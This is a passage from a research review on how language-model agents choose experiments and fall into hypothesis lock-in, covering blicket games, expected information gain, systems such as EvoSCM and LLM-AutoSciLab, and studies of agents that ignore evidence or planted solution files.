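The ideal experimenter is a program that always takes the action it expects to be most informative. It needed about 13 steps under the "and" rule and 15 under the "or" rule, so "and" rules are not harder for an agent that chooses its tests well. In a sample of its games, GPT-4o stopped after about 19 steps under the "and" rule, although it had 13 left. Stopping with steps left and dozens of rival explanations not yet ruled out fits the definition of lock-in. These figures are averages, however, and games varied widely. In some, GPT-4o probably ruled out almost all the rival explanations.

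The random agent also did worse under the "and" rule, because most combinations of objects leave the machine dark and give it little information. Some of the gap between the rules therefore reflects the difficulty of blind search rather than a preference for "or".

One of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers shows how a preference for "or" rules can survive testing. The model put objects 1 to 7 on the machine one by one, and the light came on when it added object 7. The light went out when it removed object 7 and returned when it put the object back. The model concluded that object 7 was the only blicket, but the machine actually needed objects 5 and 7 together. Because object 5 was still on the machine, both explanations predicted the same results. Testing object 7 alone would have distinguished them.

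GX-Chen and colleagues separated the choice of tests from the interpretation of results by giving several models the same records of play. Under the "and" rule, every model answered better from the ideal experimenter's record than from GPT-4o's, so poor tests were part of the problem. But only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score with the ideal record, even though it contained enough evidence to answer correctly.

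In an experiment originally designed for people, the player first saw evidence for an "and" or an "or" rule, and then an ambiguous case with new objects on the same machine. Most models leaned towards "or" even after seeing evidence for "and", as human adults do. Four-year-olds followed the evidence. GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that the models picked up the adult habit from human writing, but they did not test this.

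They also had the models list many different hypotheses at the start, treat them as equally likely and act to eliminate as many as possible. With enough hypotheses on the list, the models did as well on "and" rules as on "or" rules. This result is more encouraging than EpiCompass's small gains from extra candidates, perhaps because the possible rules in a blicket game are few and regular, so a model can easily list them.

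### Who benefits from choosing the tests

Adults may do badly on "and" rules partly because most experiments only let them watch. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let 102 adults run their own tests on a machine with four objects. Each adult in a second group of 102 watched the tests and results of one person from the first group. A third group of 102 proposed their own tests but received the results of another participant's tests.

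Under the "and" rule, 69% of those who ran their own tests identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched. Both groups had the same evidence, so the benefit came from choosing the tests. People who run a test have a question in mind when they see the result, while onlookers may have been wondering about something else.

Only 12% of the third group identified the objects correctly, while someone who knew there were two and guessed which would be right 17% of the time. Thinking up tests did not help these people when they didn't see the results of those tests. They did worse than people who only watched, possibly because some of them mistook the results they saw for the results of their own tests.

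Samiei and colleagues also ran six language models, with 24 games for each rule. The table shows how often each player found both the rule and the objects:

| Player | "Or" rule | "And" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults running their own tests | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46% | 4% |

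All six models and the adults did worse on "and" rules. A good test also reveals less under an "and" rule. If object A lights the machine on its own, A is certainly a blicket, but if A and B light it together, the cause could be A, B or the combination, and the player needs further tests. DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini averaged about eight tests in the "and" games they solved, compared with about ten for GPT-5, so they may have stopped too soon in many of the "and" games they failed.

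Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models remained below the top human players, but no model could have beaten those players because the paper defines them as the ones with perfect accuracy. GPT-5 did considerably better than the average adult on "and" rules and had nearly closed the gap between "or" and "and" rules in this small version of the task, so the gap is not a fixed limit of language models.

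Samiei and colleagues also write that models do not consistently gain from choosing their own tests. Their experiment cannot show this, because no model had to learn by watching instead. GX-Chen and colleagues come closer to this comparison with their shared records, where models gained from seeing someone else's tests when those tests were better than GPT-4o's.

### A misleading demonstration

Sometimes both the right and the wrong rule predict the result of the first test an agent sees. In the Box Task, children aged seven to ten have five minutes to open five boxes with 13 keys. A teacher on video first tells them that the key and box must be the same colour, and opens the red box with the red key. The true rule is that the number on the key must match the number of shapes on the box. The red box has one shape and the red key has the number 1, so the demonstration fits both rules. Colour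 matching fails for the other four boxes.

*Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100 children's attempts to open five boxes. Two-thirds of the children opened all five, but only 15% then applied the true rule to new boxes. Opening the boxes was poor evidence of understanding, as was success in the ARC-AGI-3 games where a model completed a level using a wrong theory.

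Qin and colleagues then gave a text version to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2. The models wrote each hypothesis as a short program that predicts whether a key will open a box. They always began with the colour rule, whereas 21 of the 100 children started with a key that broke it. The instructions presented the colour rule as fact and the models had not yet seen any results against it, so starting with it is not lock-in. In one typical run, GPT-5.2 tried colour, then shape, then colour again, and reached the number rule on its ninth turn.

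The models' hypotheses stayed close to simple, visible properties such as colour, shape and number. Qin and colleagues never saw a model propose a less obvious but still possible rule, such as that the key's number has to be odd and greater than the box's position in the row. This narrow range made the models efficient here because the true rule was simple. It would hinder them in an environment with a stranger rule, as it did for machines with an "and" rule.

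A wrong rule can also survive as part of a larger one. In one run, GPT-5.2's final program matched keys to boxes by number when the key had one and by colour when it didn't. The program opened all five boxes because the correct keys all have numbers. The colour rule wrongly predicts that the blue key with a star will open the blue box, but the task ends once the boxes are open, so the model never has to test this. Keys in this version also sometimes failed by chance, so even a failed attempt would not have been conclusive.

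The comparison with children has limits. The models' instructions listed numbers as a property of every key and box, which made the true rule easier to notice. In the version where the models had to pick up a box to count its shapes, they did so systematically after a few failures, whereas 30 of the 100 children never examined a box this way and so lacked much of the evidence for the true rule. Qin and colleagues caution against treating the language models as models of how children think.

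### Returning to the plus in LS20

Agents in ARC-AGI-3 also run checks that cannot fail. Aioanei and colleagues used other language models to review 50 plays in which their own model, a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, got stuck on a level. The model stated a rule in all 50 plays. According to the reviews, it properly tested the rule before relying on it in 11 plays, partly tested it in 25 and did not test it in 14. A partial test covered only part of the rule or would have given the same result under the alternatives the model was considering.

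One of these plays was of the painting game CD82, where the model had a table of what happens when the bucket pours in each direction. It treated the table as validated because it had completed the previous level. But its winning plan had not used any left pours, so the win was no evidence for the table's left-pour entry.

It is uncertain how often the model tests its rules. Of the 32 plays that were read twice with the same instructions, the first reading found a proper test in 8 and the second found one in 21. The readers disagreed about how deliberate an action must be to count as a test.

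In LS20, the model can be compared with people by actions alone. Walking straight to the goal, as the model did, cannot show whether the white plus is an item or a switch, but stepping on it again can. In nine of the 18 human recordings, the player turned the key again, and eight of those nine players did it in the fastest way possible, by stepping off the plus and straight back on. Across four full-length plays, the model turned the key again once, ten actions later.

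The difference between nine in 18 and one in four is weaker than it looks, because 11 of the human recordings come from an older version of the game in which the player starts in a different place. In that version, seven of 11 players turned the key again. In the current version, which the model presumably played, two of seven did. Two in seven is close to one in four, and both samples are too small to reveal a moderate difference.

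Repeated contact with the plus is also an unreliable sign of curiosity. In another set of four plays, the same model turned the first level's key five times in two plays and nine times in a third, more than any of the six human players in that comparison. In two of these plays, it had mistaken the match between key and goal for the end of the level. Its extra turns came from this misunderstanding, and counting them as tests would make the model look like a more careful experimenter than the humans.

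In 17 of the 18 human recordings, the player waited longer than usual after the key first turned, typically for 1.8 seconds. The player may have been working out what the plus did, or may have been surprised by the flash on the screen. Aioanei and colleagues suggest that a drive to understand sends people back to the plus, but they accept that the recordings don't establish a motive. A player may go back by accident or for fun, and someone who walks straight to the goal may be testing whether it opens. Researchers would need to know what the player expected before moving to tell these apart, but the recordings contain only actions, boards and times.

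## Choosing the experiment that best separates rival explanations

An agent with several explanations can look for an action whose result those explanations predict differently. There are usually more such actions than it can try, so it also has to judge which would be most informative. EpiCompass lists the pairs of hypotheses that still need separating but lets the language model choose the experiment. Other systems score the possible experiments, usually by expected information gain or a similar measure.

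### Expected information gain

Entropy measures how uncertain an agent is about which of its hypotheses is true. If the agent gives hypothesis h the probability P(h), the entropy in bits is

H(h) = −Σₕ P(h) log₂ P(h)

It is zero when the agent is certain and one bit when two hypotheses are equally likely. An experiment a can have several outcomes o, and each would leave the agent with new probabilities and a new entropy. Expected information gain is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the experiment:

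EIG(a) = H(h) − Σₒ P(o | a) H(h | o, a)

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this measure in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956).

To use this formula directly, the agent has to work out its new beliefs for every possible outcome. There is an easier version. The total uncertainty about the hypothesis and the outcome together is the same whichever of the two the agent learns first:

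H(h) + Σₕ P(h) H(o | h, a) = H(o | a) + Σₒ P(o | a) H(h | o, a)

Rearranging this gives

EIG(a) = H(o | a) − Σₕ P(h) H(o | h, a)

The first term is the agent's uncertainty about the outcome. The second is the uncertainty due to chance, which would remain even if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. When each hypothesis predicts one outcome with certainty, the second term is zero and the expected information gain equals the entropy of the outcome.

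The second term matters when outcomes are noisy. Suppose a lamp flickers on and off at random and every hypothesis predicts this. The outcome of watching the lamp has one bit of entropy, but the same bit remains under each hypothesis, so the information gain is zero. An agent that looked only for unpredictable outcomes would keep watching the lamp anyway.

### A tile and a gate

An agent steps on a tile, and a light on a gate turns green. The agent considers three accounts:

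- The tile held an item, which the agent has collected and which opens the gate for good (probability 0.6).
- The tile is a switch that has unlocked the gate, and a second step will lock it again (0.3).
- The gate unlocks by itself after a few moves, and the tile does nothing (0.1).

| Experiment | Item | Switch | Timer | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the gate | Opens | Opens | Opens | 0 bits |
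| Step on the tile again | Stays green | Turns red | Stays green | 0.88 bits |
| Restart and avoid the tile | Stays red | Stays red | Turns green | 0.47 bits |

Walking to the gate has only one possible outcome under these accounts, so its entropy is zero. For the second test, the agent expects the light to turn red with probability 0.3 and to stay green with probability 0.7:

0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) + 0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) = 0.88 bits

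The same calculation with 0.1 and 0.9 gives 0.47 bits for the third test. The agent starts with 1.30 bits of uncertainty, so stepping on the tile again should remove about two-thirds of it.

The ranking changes as results come in. If the light stays green, the switch account is ruled out and the probability of the item account rises to 0.6/0.7, or 86%. Restarting and avoiding the tile is then worth 0.59 bits instead of 0.47. Unreliable mechanisms also change how much a test is worth. If a working switch responded only 80% of the time, the tile test would be worth 0.58 bits, because a green light would no longer rule the switch out.

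Now suppose the agent has become overconfident and gives the three accounts probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The tile test separates the item from the switch as well as before, but the formula now gives it an expected information gain of only 0.08 bits, because the probabilities the agent puts into it are wrong. An agent that has counted uninformative successes as evidence, like the one in the previous section that reached 97% confidence, will calculate that it has almost nothing left to learn. Ranking experiments by expected information gain therefore does little to help an agent that is already locked in, unless something also keeps its probabilities realistic.

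Ranking experiments doesn't help if the true account is not among those the agent is considering. Suppose the tile is really a switch that locks the gate only on the third step. The agent runs the best test on its list, the light stays green, and the agent's confidence in the item account rises from 60% to 86%, even though that account is false.

### What a test costs

Tests use up actions, and one simple way to allow for this is to subtract a cost from the gain:

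score(a) = EIG(a) − λ × cost(a)

λ is the number of bits a test must yield per action to be worth running. But bits are only useful if they change what the agent does, so it can be better to count everything in actions. Suppose the tile test takes two actions, plus two more to unlock the gate again if the tile turns out to be a switch, and that missing the switch would waste 20 actions on later levels. With a 30% chance of a switch, the test takes 2.6 actions on average and saves 6. At the overconfident agent's estimate of 1%, it takes about 2 and saves 0.2, so the agent skips it.

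Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, combine information and cost in a single quantity called expected free energy. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which agents choose the actions that make this quantity low:

G(a) = expected cost − gain about states − gain about parameters − gain about models

States are facts about the current situation, such as the colour of a hidden object. Models are rival rules, and parameters are the detailed probabilities of each outcome in each situation. An agent that seeks information about parameters favours combinations it has rarely tried, even if all its remaining rules predict the same result for them. It can learn about models only from situations where the rules predict different results.

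Friston and colleagues tested this in a simulated game with three coloured balls. The agent can look at only one ball at a time. It chooses a colour and learns whether the choice was correct. The correct colour is that of the left ball if the centre ball is red, the centre ball if it is green, and the right ball if it is blue. The agent starts with 81 candidate rules of this form, including the true one, and adopts a rule once the odds for it pass a threshold.

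Until the agent adopts a rule, it has no preference between correct and incorrect answers. It therefore has no incentive to act on a promising early guess, but its score falls while it explores. Once it has adopted a rule, it starts to prefer correct answers.

In 64 simulated games, the full agent needed 19.4 rounds on average to find the rule. Without the information gains about models and parameters, it needed 28.5, and its final score fell from 150 to 89. Without any information gain, it failed to find the rule within 64 rounds in about half the games. Friston and colleagues removed only the gain about models in a single illustrated game, and the agent still had two plausible rules after 32 rounds. This fits the idea that the term matters most when few rivals remain, but one game is little evidence for its separate contribution.

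In one of the 64 games, the agent adopted a wrong rule after six rounds, even though the threshold for adopting a rule was 16 natural units of log odds, or nearly nine million to one. If the calculated odds had been accurate, a mistake in so few games would have been almost impossible. The approximation must therefore sometimes overstate the evidence, and when it does, even a very strict threshold can't prevent lock-in.

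Friston and colleagues also argue that an agent can learn to infer but "cannot learn to be curious", because the most informative action depends on beliefs that change with experience. This argument shows that a fixed mapping from the current observation to an action isn't enough. But a language model chooses actions based on its whole context, which can include its past experiments, so the argument doesn't rule out training one to choose good tests.

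ARC-AGI-3 was the main inspiration for this work, but the simulation solves only part of that challenge because the agent is given the structure of its world and a list of candidate rules that includes the correct one.

### LLM-AutoSciLab: looking where the formulas disagree

A language model has no such list and has to write its own. Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, split this work between a small model that supplies variety and a larger one that organises the results. Each round has five steps:

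1. The small model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposes formulas in batches of five. The system discards those that don't run and groups the rest by structure, ignoring the values of constants. It stops when a new batch hardly changes the distribution over groups, or after 20 samples.
2. The larger model, GPT-4o-mini, reads a summary of the groups and the past results. It returns a main hypothesis, some alternatives and the regions where experiments might separate them.
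3. The system samples possible experiments from those regions and runs a few on which the formulas disagree most.
4. From time to time, it fits the formulas to all the data and searches for better ones with PySR, a program that finds equations.
5. It checks how stable the best formula is. If stability is high enough, the next experiments refine that formula instead of comparing it with rivals.

The disagreement score for an experiment x is the spread of the K predictions on a logarithmic scale:

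Δ(x) = Std(log₁₀ f₁(x), …, log₁₀ f_K(x))

In the EpiCompass example, the inverse-square law and the power-1.5 law make the same prediction at distance 1, so the score is zero. At distance 4, their predictions differ by a factor of two. At distance 100, they predict 0.0008 and 0.008, a factor of ten, and the score is more than three times as high as at distance 4.

The score has no second term to account for chance. In a real laboratory, a force of 0.0008 might be too small to measure, in which case the experiment at distance 100 would reveal nothing. Kabra and colleagues ran their main tests without noise, where this weakness doesn't show. The score also gives each formula equal weight, so a far-fetched formula has as much influence as a likely one. However, equal weighting also prevents overconfidence in a favourite formula from making a good test look worthless.

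The switch to refinement is riskier. The system refits the formula to many random samples of its own data and compares the predictions to score the formula's stability from 0 to 1. It switches when the score exceeds 0.9. But resampling can't add observations from places the agent never tried. If all the agent's measurements come from a range where a wrong formula fits well, the refits may agree closely and the system may stop looking for rivals too early. It recalculates stability as it goes, so it can return to comparing formulas if the score drops.

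Kabra and colleagues used three benchmarks: NewtonBench, ActiveSciBench-Chem and ActiveSciBench-GRN. In the last of these, the agent changes the activity of genes and has to work out which genes activate or repress which others. The table shows how often each method found the correct formula or the exact gene network:

| Method | NewtonBench | ActiveSciBench-Chem | ActiveSciBench-GRN |
|---|---|---|---|
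| Random experiments | 24.1% | 7.9% | 2.2% |
| Disagreement within a fixed list of formulas | 11.1% | 31.6% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini choosing its own experiments | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |
| LLM-AutoSciLab | 67.6% | 35.1% | 31.1% |

LLM-AutoSciLab's lead on NewtonBench is large, but its lead on ActiveSciBench-Chem is doubtful because the percentages suggest that the methods ran on different sets of tasks. LLM-AutoSciLab's percentages fit 20 successes in 57 tasks, 21 of which were hard. Those of the fixed-list method fit 12 successes in 38 tasks, only three of which were hard. If those counts are right, LLM-AutoSciLab solved 11 of 36 easy and medium tasks and the fixed-list method solved 12 of 35, so the lead comes entirely from the hard tasks.

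According to the appendix, the system also uses a score that a real investigator would not have: a formula's error measured against the true law. The memory passed to the language model can include this error, and the system keeps an earlier formula as its final answer if that formula's error was clearly lower. Kabra and colleagues do not report how much the score contributed.

They also removed the system's components one at a time and report that removing disagreement-driven selection substantially lowered performance on all three benchmarks. This supports the central idea, since the rest of the system stayed in place. Their efficiency figures are less clear. In one passage they say the second-best method on NewtonBench could not catch up even with five times as many experiments, but in another they report that the strongest competitors needed only 2.6 to 3.1 times as many.

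### EvoSCM: predictions fixed in advance

*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses structural causal models as hypotheses. Each one specifies which variables affect which others, the equations that connect them, the values of the constants and any hidden causes. A program can therefore calculate what each hypothesis predicts will happen if the agent sets a variable to a chosen value.

In the physics tasks, EvoSCM begins with three to six hypotheses of different structure and gives them equal weight, whatever confidence the language model expresses. Zhao and colleagues did this so that a familiar textbook law would not have an advantage before the first experiment. Equal weighting also avoids the problem of the overconfident agent at the gate, which expected only 0.08 bits of information from a useful test.

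In each round, the language model proposes two to four experiments and records what every hypothesis predicts for each. EvoSCM runs the experiment on which the predictions differ most, giving more weight to likelier hypotheses. After the experiment, the model describes what each hypothesis got wrong and makes the smallest change that would fix it. EvoSCM then checks each revised hypothesis against all earlier results and discards it if it fails.

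One run on a gene network shows how this can correct an early mistake. After four observations, the agent preferred a hypothesis in which gene B activates gene C, because it fitted the data better than the correct one, in which B represses C. EvoSCM then chose experiments where the two hypotheses made different predictions. In one, the incorrect hypothesis predicted a reading of 6.69 and the correct one predicted 0.60. The result was 1.61. In another, they predicted 24.56 and 78.25, and the result was 115.25. Neither hypothesis predicted the readings accurately, but the correct one was closer both times, and after 16 observations the agent preferred it.

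A hypothesis can fit the results of such a comparison better than its rival and still be wrong. In a simulated world where a force fades unusually fast with distance, two hypotheses made matching predictions far from the source, but their predictions differed by a factor of 2.39 very close to it. EvoSCM chose a pair of measurements there instead of a scan over many distances, which would have required twice the resources and had a lower information score. One prediction missed the result by 4.1 standard deviations and the other by 12.0. The test clearly favoured the first hypothesis, but its error was still large enough to be a reason to keep revising it.

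On the public DiscoverPhysics worlds, Zhao and colleagues compared EvoSCM with the benchmark's own agent:

| Language model | Passed, own agent | Passed, EvoSCM | Experiments, own agent | Experiments, EvoSCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.9% | 38.1% | 1,045 | 736 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.3% | 56.4% | 2,206 | 1,685 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.8% | 43.8% | 5,296 | 3,543 |

With GPT-5.5, the percentages correspond to 4 and 31 passes in 55 runs, a difference far too large to be due to chance. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the gain is only nine points, although EvoSCM still used a third fewer experiments. A stronger model may already do much of what EvoSCM does.

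On ActiveSciBench-GRN, EvoSCM found the exact network in 70% of runs with Qwen3.6-35B and 77% with GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 28% and 19% for the benchmark's own agent. Both agents received a description of the five possible families of networks, so the correct family was always one they had been told about.

To find out what matters, Zhao and colleagues disabled parts of the system on DiscoverPhysics with GPT-5.5. The explanation score is a grade for the agent's written account of the physics:

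| Version | Explanation score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Full EvoSCM | 75.1% | 0.00028 |
| Free rewriting instead of targeted revisions | 70.7% | 0.00055 |
| Predictions not fixed in advance | 63.5% | 0.0048 |
| Only one hypothesis | 63.3% | 0.0068 |
| Hypotheses in ordinary text | 48.2% | 0.078 |
| Random experiments | 47.5% | 0.105 |

Choosing experiments at random lowered the score most, by 28 points, but that loss overstates what disagreement between hypotheses adds. The version with only one hypothesis had no disagreement to guide its choices, yet it scored 16 points higher than the version with random experiments. The language model can evidently choose fairly good experiments without comparing rival hypotheses.

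Recording predictions in advance added about 12 points. Without this step, the model explains the result after seeing it and can make almost any hypothesis appear to fit. An agent in a game could also write down its prediction before each move without using any extra actions.

Some of the improvement over the benchmark's own agent may have other causes. For the physics tasks, EvoSCM also tracks a set of standard checks, such as reversing the sign of each input and measuring over an eightfold range of distances. These checks suit the kinds of laws in DiscoverPhysics well and don't depend on the agent's hypotheses.

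### When no available experiment can decide

Sometimes every experiment the agent can run has an expected gain of zero for a particular question. *LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) uses identifiability to detect this. A parameter is identifiable if the possible observations would determine its value.

One example is a drug taken by mouth. Its concentration in the blood depends on the fraction F of the dose that the body absorbs and the volume V in which the drug spreads, but only through the ratio F/V. If both are 10% larger, the concentration over time is the same, so taking blood samples more often or for longer cannot separate F from V. Injecting the drug into a vein separates them because the whole dose then reaches the blood and F is known to be 1.

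LLM-IDEA finds such cases by calculating how each prediction fᵢ responds to a small change in each parameter θⱼ:

Sᵢⱼ = ∂fᵢ / ∂θⱼ

If the rank of this matrix is lower than the number of parameters, some combination of changes leaves all the predictions as they were. The drug model has four parameters, but with oral doses the rank is three. The program then checks whether any other experiment of the same kind would reveal the hidden combination, and it reaches one of three verdicts:

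- The data are sufficient, and the agent needs to search harder for the right law.
- A different experiment of the same kind would help.
- No experiment of this kind can help, and the agent needs a new kind or should report only what it can determine.

An agent that stops testing because no available test can separate the rival explanations is not locked in. More testing would waste its budget.

A language model does not reliably notice the problem on its own. In a small demonstration, Shetty and Braga-Neto told a model which parameter was unidentifiable and offered it two options, only one of which could help. The model chose the useless option in two of five scored calls. The program's check would have ended those two attempts before any experiment ran.

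Unidentifiable questions seem to be rare in ODEBench, a standard collection of equations, where 60 of 62 systems with unknown constants were identifiable from the start. They may matter more in DiscoverPhysics. Shetty and Braga-Neto found two public worlds where the grading scheme rewards a distinction that no permitted experiment can make. All 15 submissions with accurate predictions in those worlds failed the explanation grade, while five of nine failed it in the identifiable worlds. Some failures on this benchmark are therefore not evidence of poor experiments or stubborn beliefs.

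Shetty and Braga-Neto built a simulated world in which two bodies carry hidden charges, and only the product of the charges affects their motion. Agents that saw several pairs of bodies reached the third of four levels of discovery in all eight runs, while agents that saw one pair did so in one of eight. This is the paper's most striking result, but it is weaker evidence because the first group also had extra fitting tools and instructions mentioning that each body had an unobserved property, which is most of what the third level requires. Shetty and Braga-Neto acknowledge both differences and treat the result as a check that the simulated world works as designed.

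The method can also miss a second solution far from the agent's current estimate, because it examines only small changes around that estimate. In the drug model, swapping the absorption and elimination rates and adjusting F produces an identical curve, but the matrix does not show this. The method does not address hypotheses the agent has missed, since it can analyse only the model the agent has proposed.

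### The case for random experiments

Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman (2022), in *Against Theory-Motivated Experimentation in Science*, question whether theories should guide the choice of experiments. They simulated groups of scientists who run experiments, build theories and learn from one another. The simulated scientists who chose experiments at random developed the most informative and predictive theories. Those who tried to confirm a theory, falsify it or settle a disagreement collected samples that were less representative and easier to explain, and they ended up with theories that explained their own data well but misrepresented the world.

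The agent at the gate has the same weakness, because it runs only experiments on which its explanations disagree and never sets out to check what they all assume. A random experiment may expose a mistake they share, but one chosen to separate them will do so only by luck.

Kabra and colleagues' results on NewtonBench are consistent with this. Random experiments led to the correct formula in 24% of cases, compared with 11% when experiments were chosen by disagreement among a fixed list of formulas. A list written in advance is likely to lack NewtonBench's altered laws. But on the easy tasks of ActiveSciBench-Chem, which use standard enzyme laws, the fixed list reached 78% and random experiments 33%. Theory-driven experiments seem to help when the true explanation is on the list or close to it, and to mislead otherwise.

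LLM-AutoSciLab and EvoSCM both revise their lists of hypotheses as results arrive, which partly answers the objection. EvoSCM did far better with chosen experiments than with random ones, even though its first hypotheses could all have been wrong. But new hypotheses help only if the existing data contain some sign that they are needed, and an agent that has measured only where its first hypotheses disagreed may lack that sign.

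Choosing experiments at random is also much less practical in a game than in a simulation where every experiment is equally easy to run. An agent that moves at random in LS20 will rarely reach the goal with the right key, so it will rarely see what happens when it does. Even in the blicket game, where an agent can test any combination of objects, the random agent ruled out fewer explanations than the ideal experimenter. But the ideal experimenter started with the true explanation on its list, and an agent in an unfamiliar game can't count on that.

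EvoSCM combines the two approaches in the gene-network tasks, spending the first four of its 20 experiments on random settings and choosing the other 16 by disagreement. The random experiments give the agent some data chosen independently of its hypotheses. Zhao and colleagues did not vary the share of random experiments, so their results do not show whether one-fifth is too little or too much.

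## Evidence that is seen but does not change the explanation

A well-chosen experiment helps only if its result changes what the agent believes. Suppose an agent playing LS20 thinks it has collected the white plus. It steps on the same tile again, and the key turns. The agent may not notice the turn and so never mention it in its reasoning. It may write that the key turned but not ask what that means. Or it may write that an item it had already collected could not have turned the key, but still plan the next level as if it had collected the item.

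The three cases would produce much the same list of moves, but they need different remedies. An agent that missed the turn needs something to point it out, perhaps a note that the harness computes. An agent that noted the turn and moved on needs to compare it with what its hypothesis predicted. Neither remedy would help an agent that has already recognised the contradiction. Yu and colleagues' category of cognitive errors covers only this last case.

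### Solutions that agents find and leave unused

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) left the complete solution to a task where the agent was likely to come across it. They used three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench (varied command-line jobs), SWE-Bench Verified (real bugs in software projects) and AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as managing email). In the first two, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, it was a command whose help text stated that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

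They counted the solution as found if it appeared in the output of one of the agent's commands, and as used if a later command referred to it. Three models made ten attempts at each task:

| Benchmark | Runs that found the solution | Runs that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

An agent might leave the solution alone because it suspects a trap. To check this, Engländer and colleagues took the runs in which the agent found the solution and didn't use it. They had a language model, GLM-4.7, read the agent's reasoning over the three turns after each sighting:

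| Model and benchmark | Never mentioned it | Mentioned it, took no action | Preferred its own approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Terminal-Bench | 50.0% | 44.6% | 4.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-Bench Verified | 96.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, AppWorld | 78.3% | 21.0% | 0.7% |
| GLM-4.7, Terminal-Bench | 75.7% | 19.5% | 1.8% |
| GLM-4.7, SWE-Bench Verified | 98.5% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| GLM-4.7, AppWorld | 99.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

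In the few remaining runs, the agent planned to use the solution but never did. GLM-4.7 classified no run as one in which the agent suspected a trap. The classification used only what the agents wrote, so an agent that avoided the file without giving a reason would count as never having mentioned it.

In most of these failures the agent does not notice the solution, but in some it does. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution in about half of the runs where it did not use it. In one AppWorld run, it listed "solution" among the available apps and went straight on to the phone commands.

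The models could use the solution when something drew their attention to it. Without help, gpt-oss-120b used it in 37% of Terminal-Bench runs. This rose to 53% when a message asked the agent, when it first saw the solution, whether anything it had seen might be relevant, and to 95% when the task told it to run the file. An obvious file name made no difference on SWE-Bench Verified, where the model used a file called SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md in 7% of runs and one called SOLUTION.sh in 8%.

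More reasoning helped on Terminal-Bench, where gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of runs at low effort and 37% at high effort. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning between turns didn't help, as it used the solution in 36% of runs with that reasoning and 40% without it. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, better memory raised scores a great deal. The results probably differ because the Terminal-Bench agents hadn't forgotten the information they needed.

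Ignoring a useful file differs from lock-in because the file is only a shortcut, and its presence doesn't contradict anything the agent believes about its environment. An agent can understand the task correctly, ignore the file and still succeed. In both cases, though, the agent reads each result for what its plan needs and overlooks the rest. An agent in LS20 that is watching the figure it controls could similarly miss a change to the key in the corner. But the rates for solution files don't apply to refutations, since an agent that has written down a prediction should notice more easily when it fails.

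### Contrary results in scientific tasks

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied evidence that does bear on a hypothesis. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks mainly required following a procedure, such as running a molecular simulation, while others required inferring something hidden, such as the ions in a solution or the structure of a molecule. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all now well behind the best models.

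To see how the agents reasoned, Ríos-García and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotate 626 records in two passes. In one pass it labelled parts of each message as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement or commitment. In the other it drew links between these parts, for example from a result to a hypothesis it contradicts, or from a hypothesis to its revised version. They then searched the resulting graphs for patterns, counting a result as ignored if no link led from it to any later step.

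By this measure, agents ignored evidence in 68% of records and revised a hypothesis after a refutation in 26%. The models differed considerably:

| Share of records with | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| A revision after a refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| A contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

The 68% is the share of records with at least one unused result, not the share of results that agents ignored. The annotating model had to label every tool output as evidence, however routine, and leave out any link it was unsure of, so a long record will almost always contain a result counted as ignored. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to make the most tool calls, ignored evidence in the most records and also revised its hypotheses most often. Three experts reviewed 25 records and agreed with about 96%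 of the annotations, but checking existing links is a poor way to find missing ones.

An agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise, so the 26% isn't a success rate either. The unresolved contradictions, which appear in 8% to 24% of records, are closer to the more serious form of lock-in.

In one such record, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was identifying a molecule and proposed an isopropyl ester. It simulated the ester's spectrum and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had three. It wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester". Then it attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer.

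The example of ignored evidence is less clear. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, and according to the annotation it never used the list. But the model wrote that it was looking at the list and would focus on the candidates with a certain chemical group, so it noticed the evidence but used it poorly.

Agents may also revise a belief without announcing it. In another record, GPT-4o mistook a folder for a file. A later version of its script used a file inside that folder, so it had apparently corrected the mistake, although according to the annotation it kept the belief to the end.

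Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the base model matters much more than the harness. In their statistical model of task success, the language model's reasoning ability, estimated from separate test questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance. The domain and breadth of the task accounted for 30.1%, and the harness for 1.5%.

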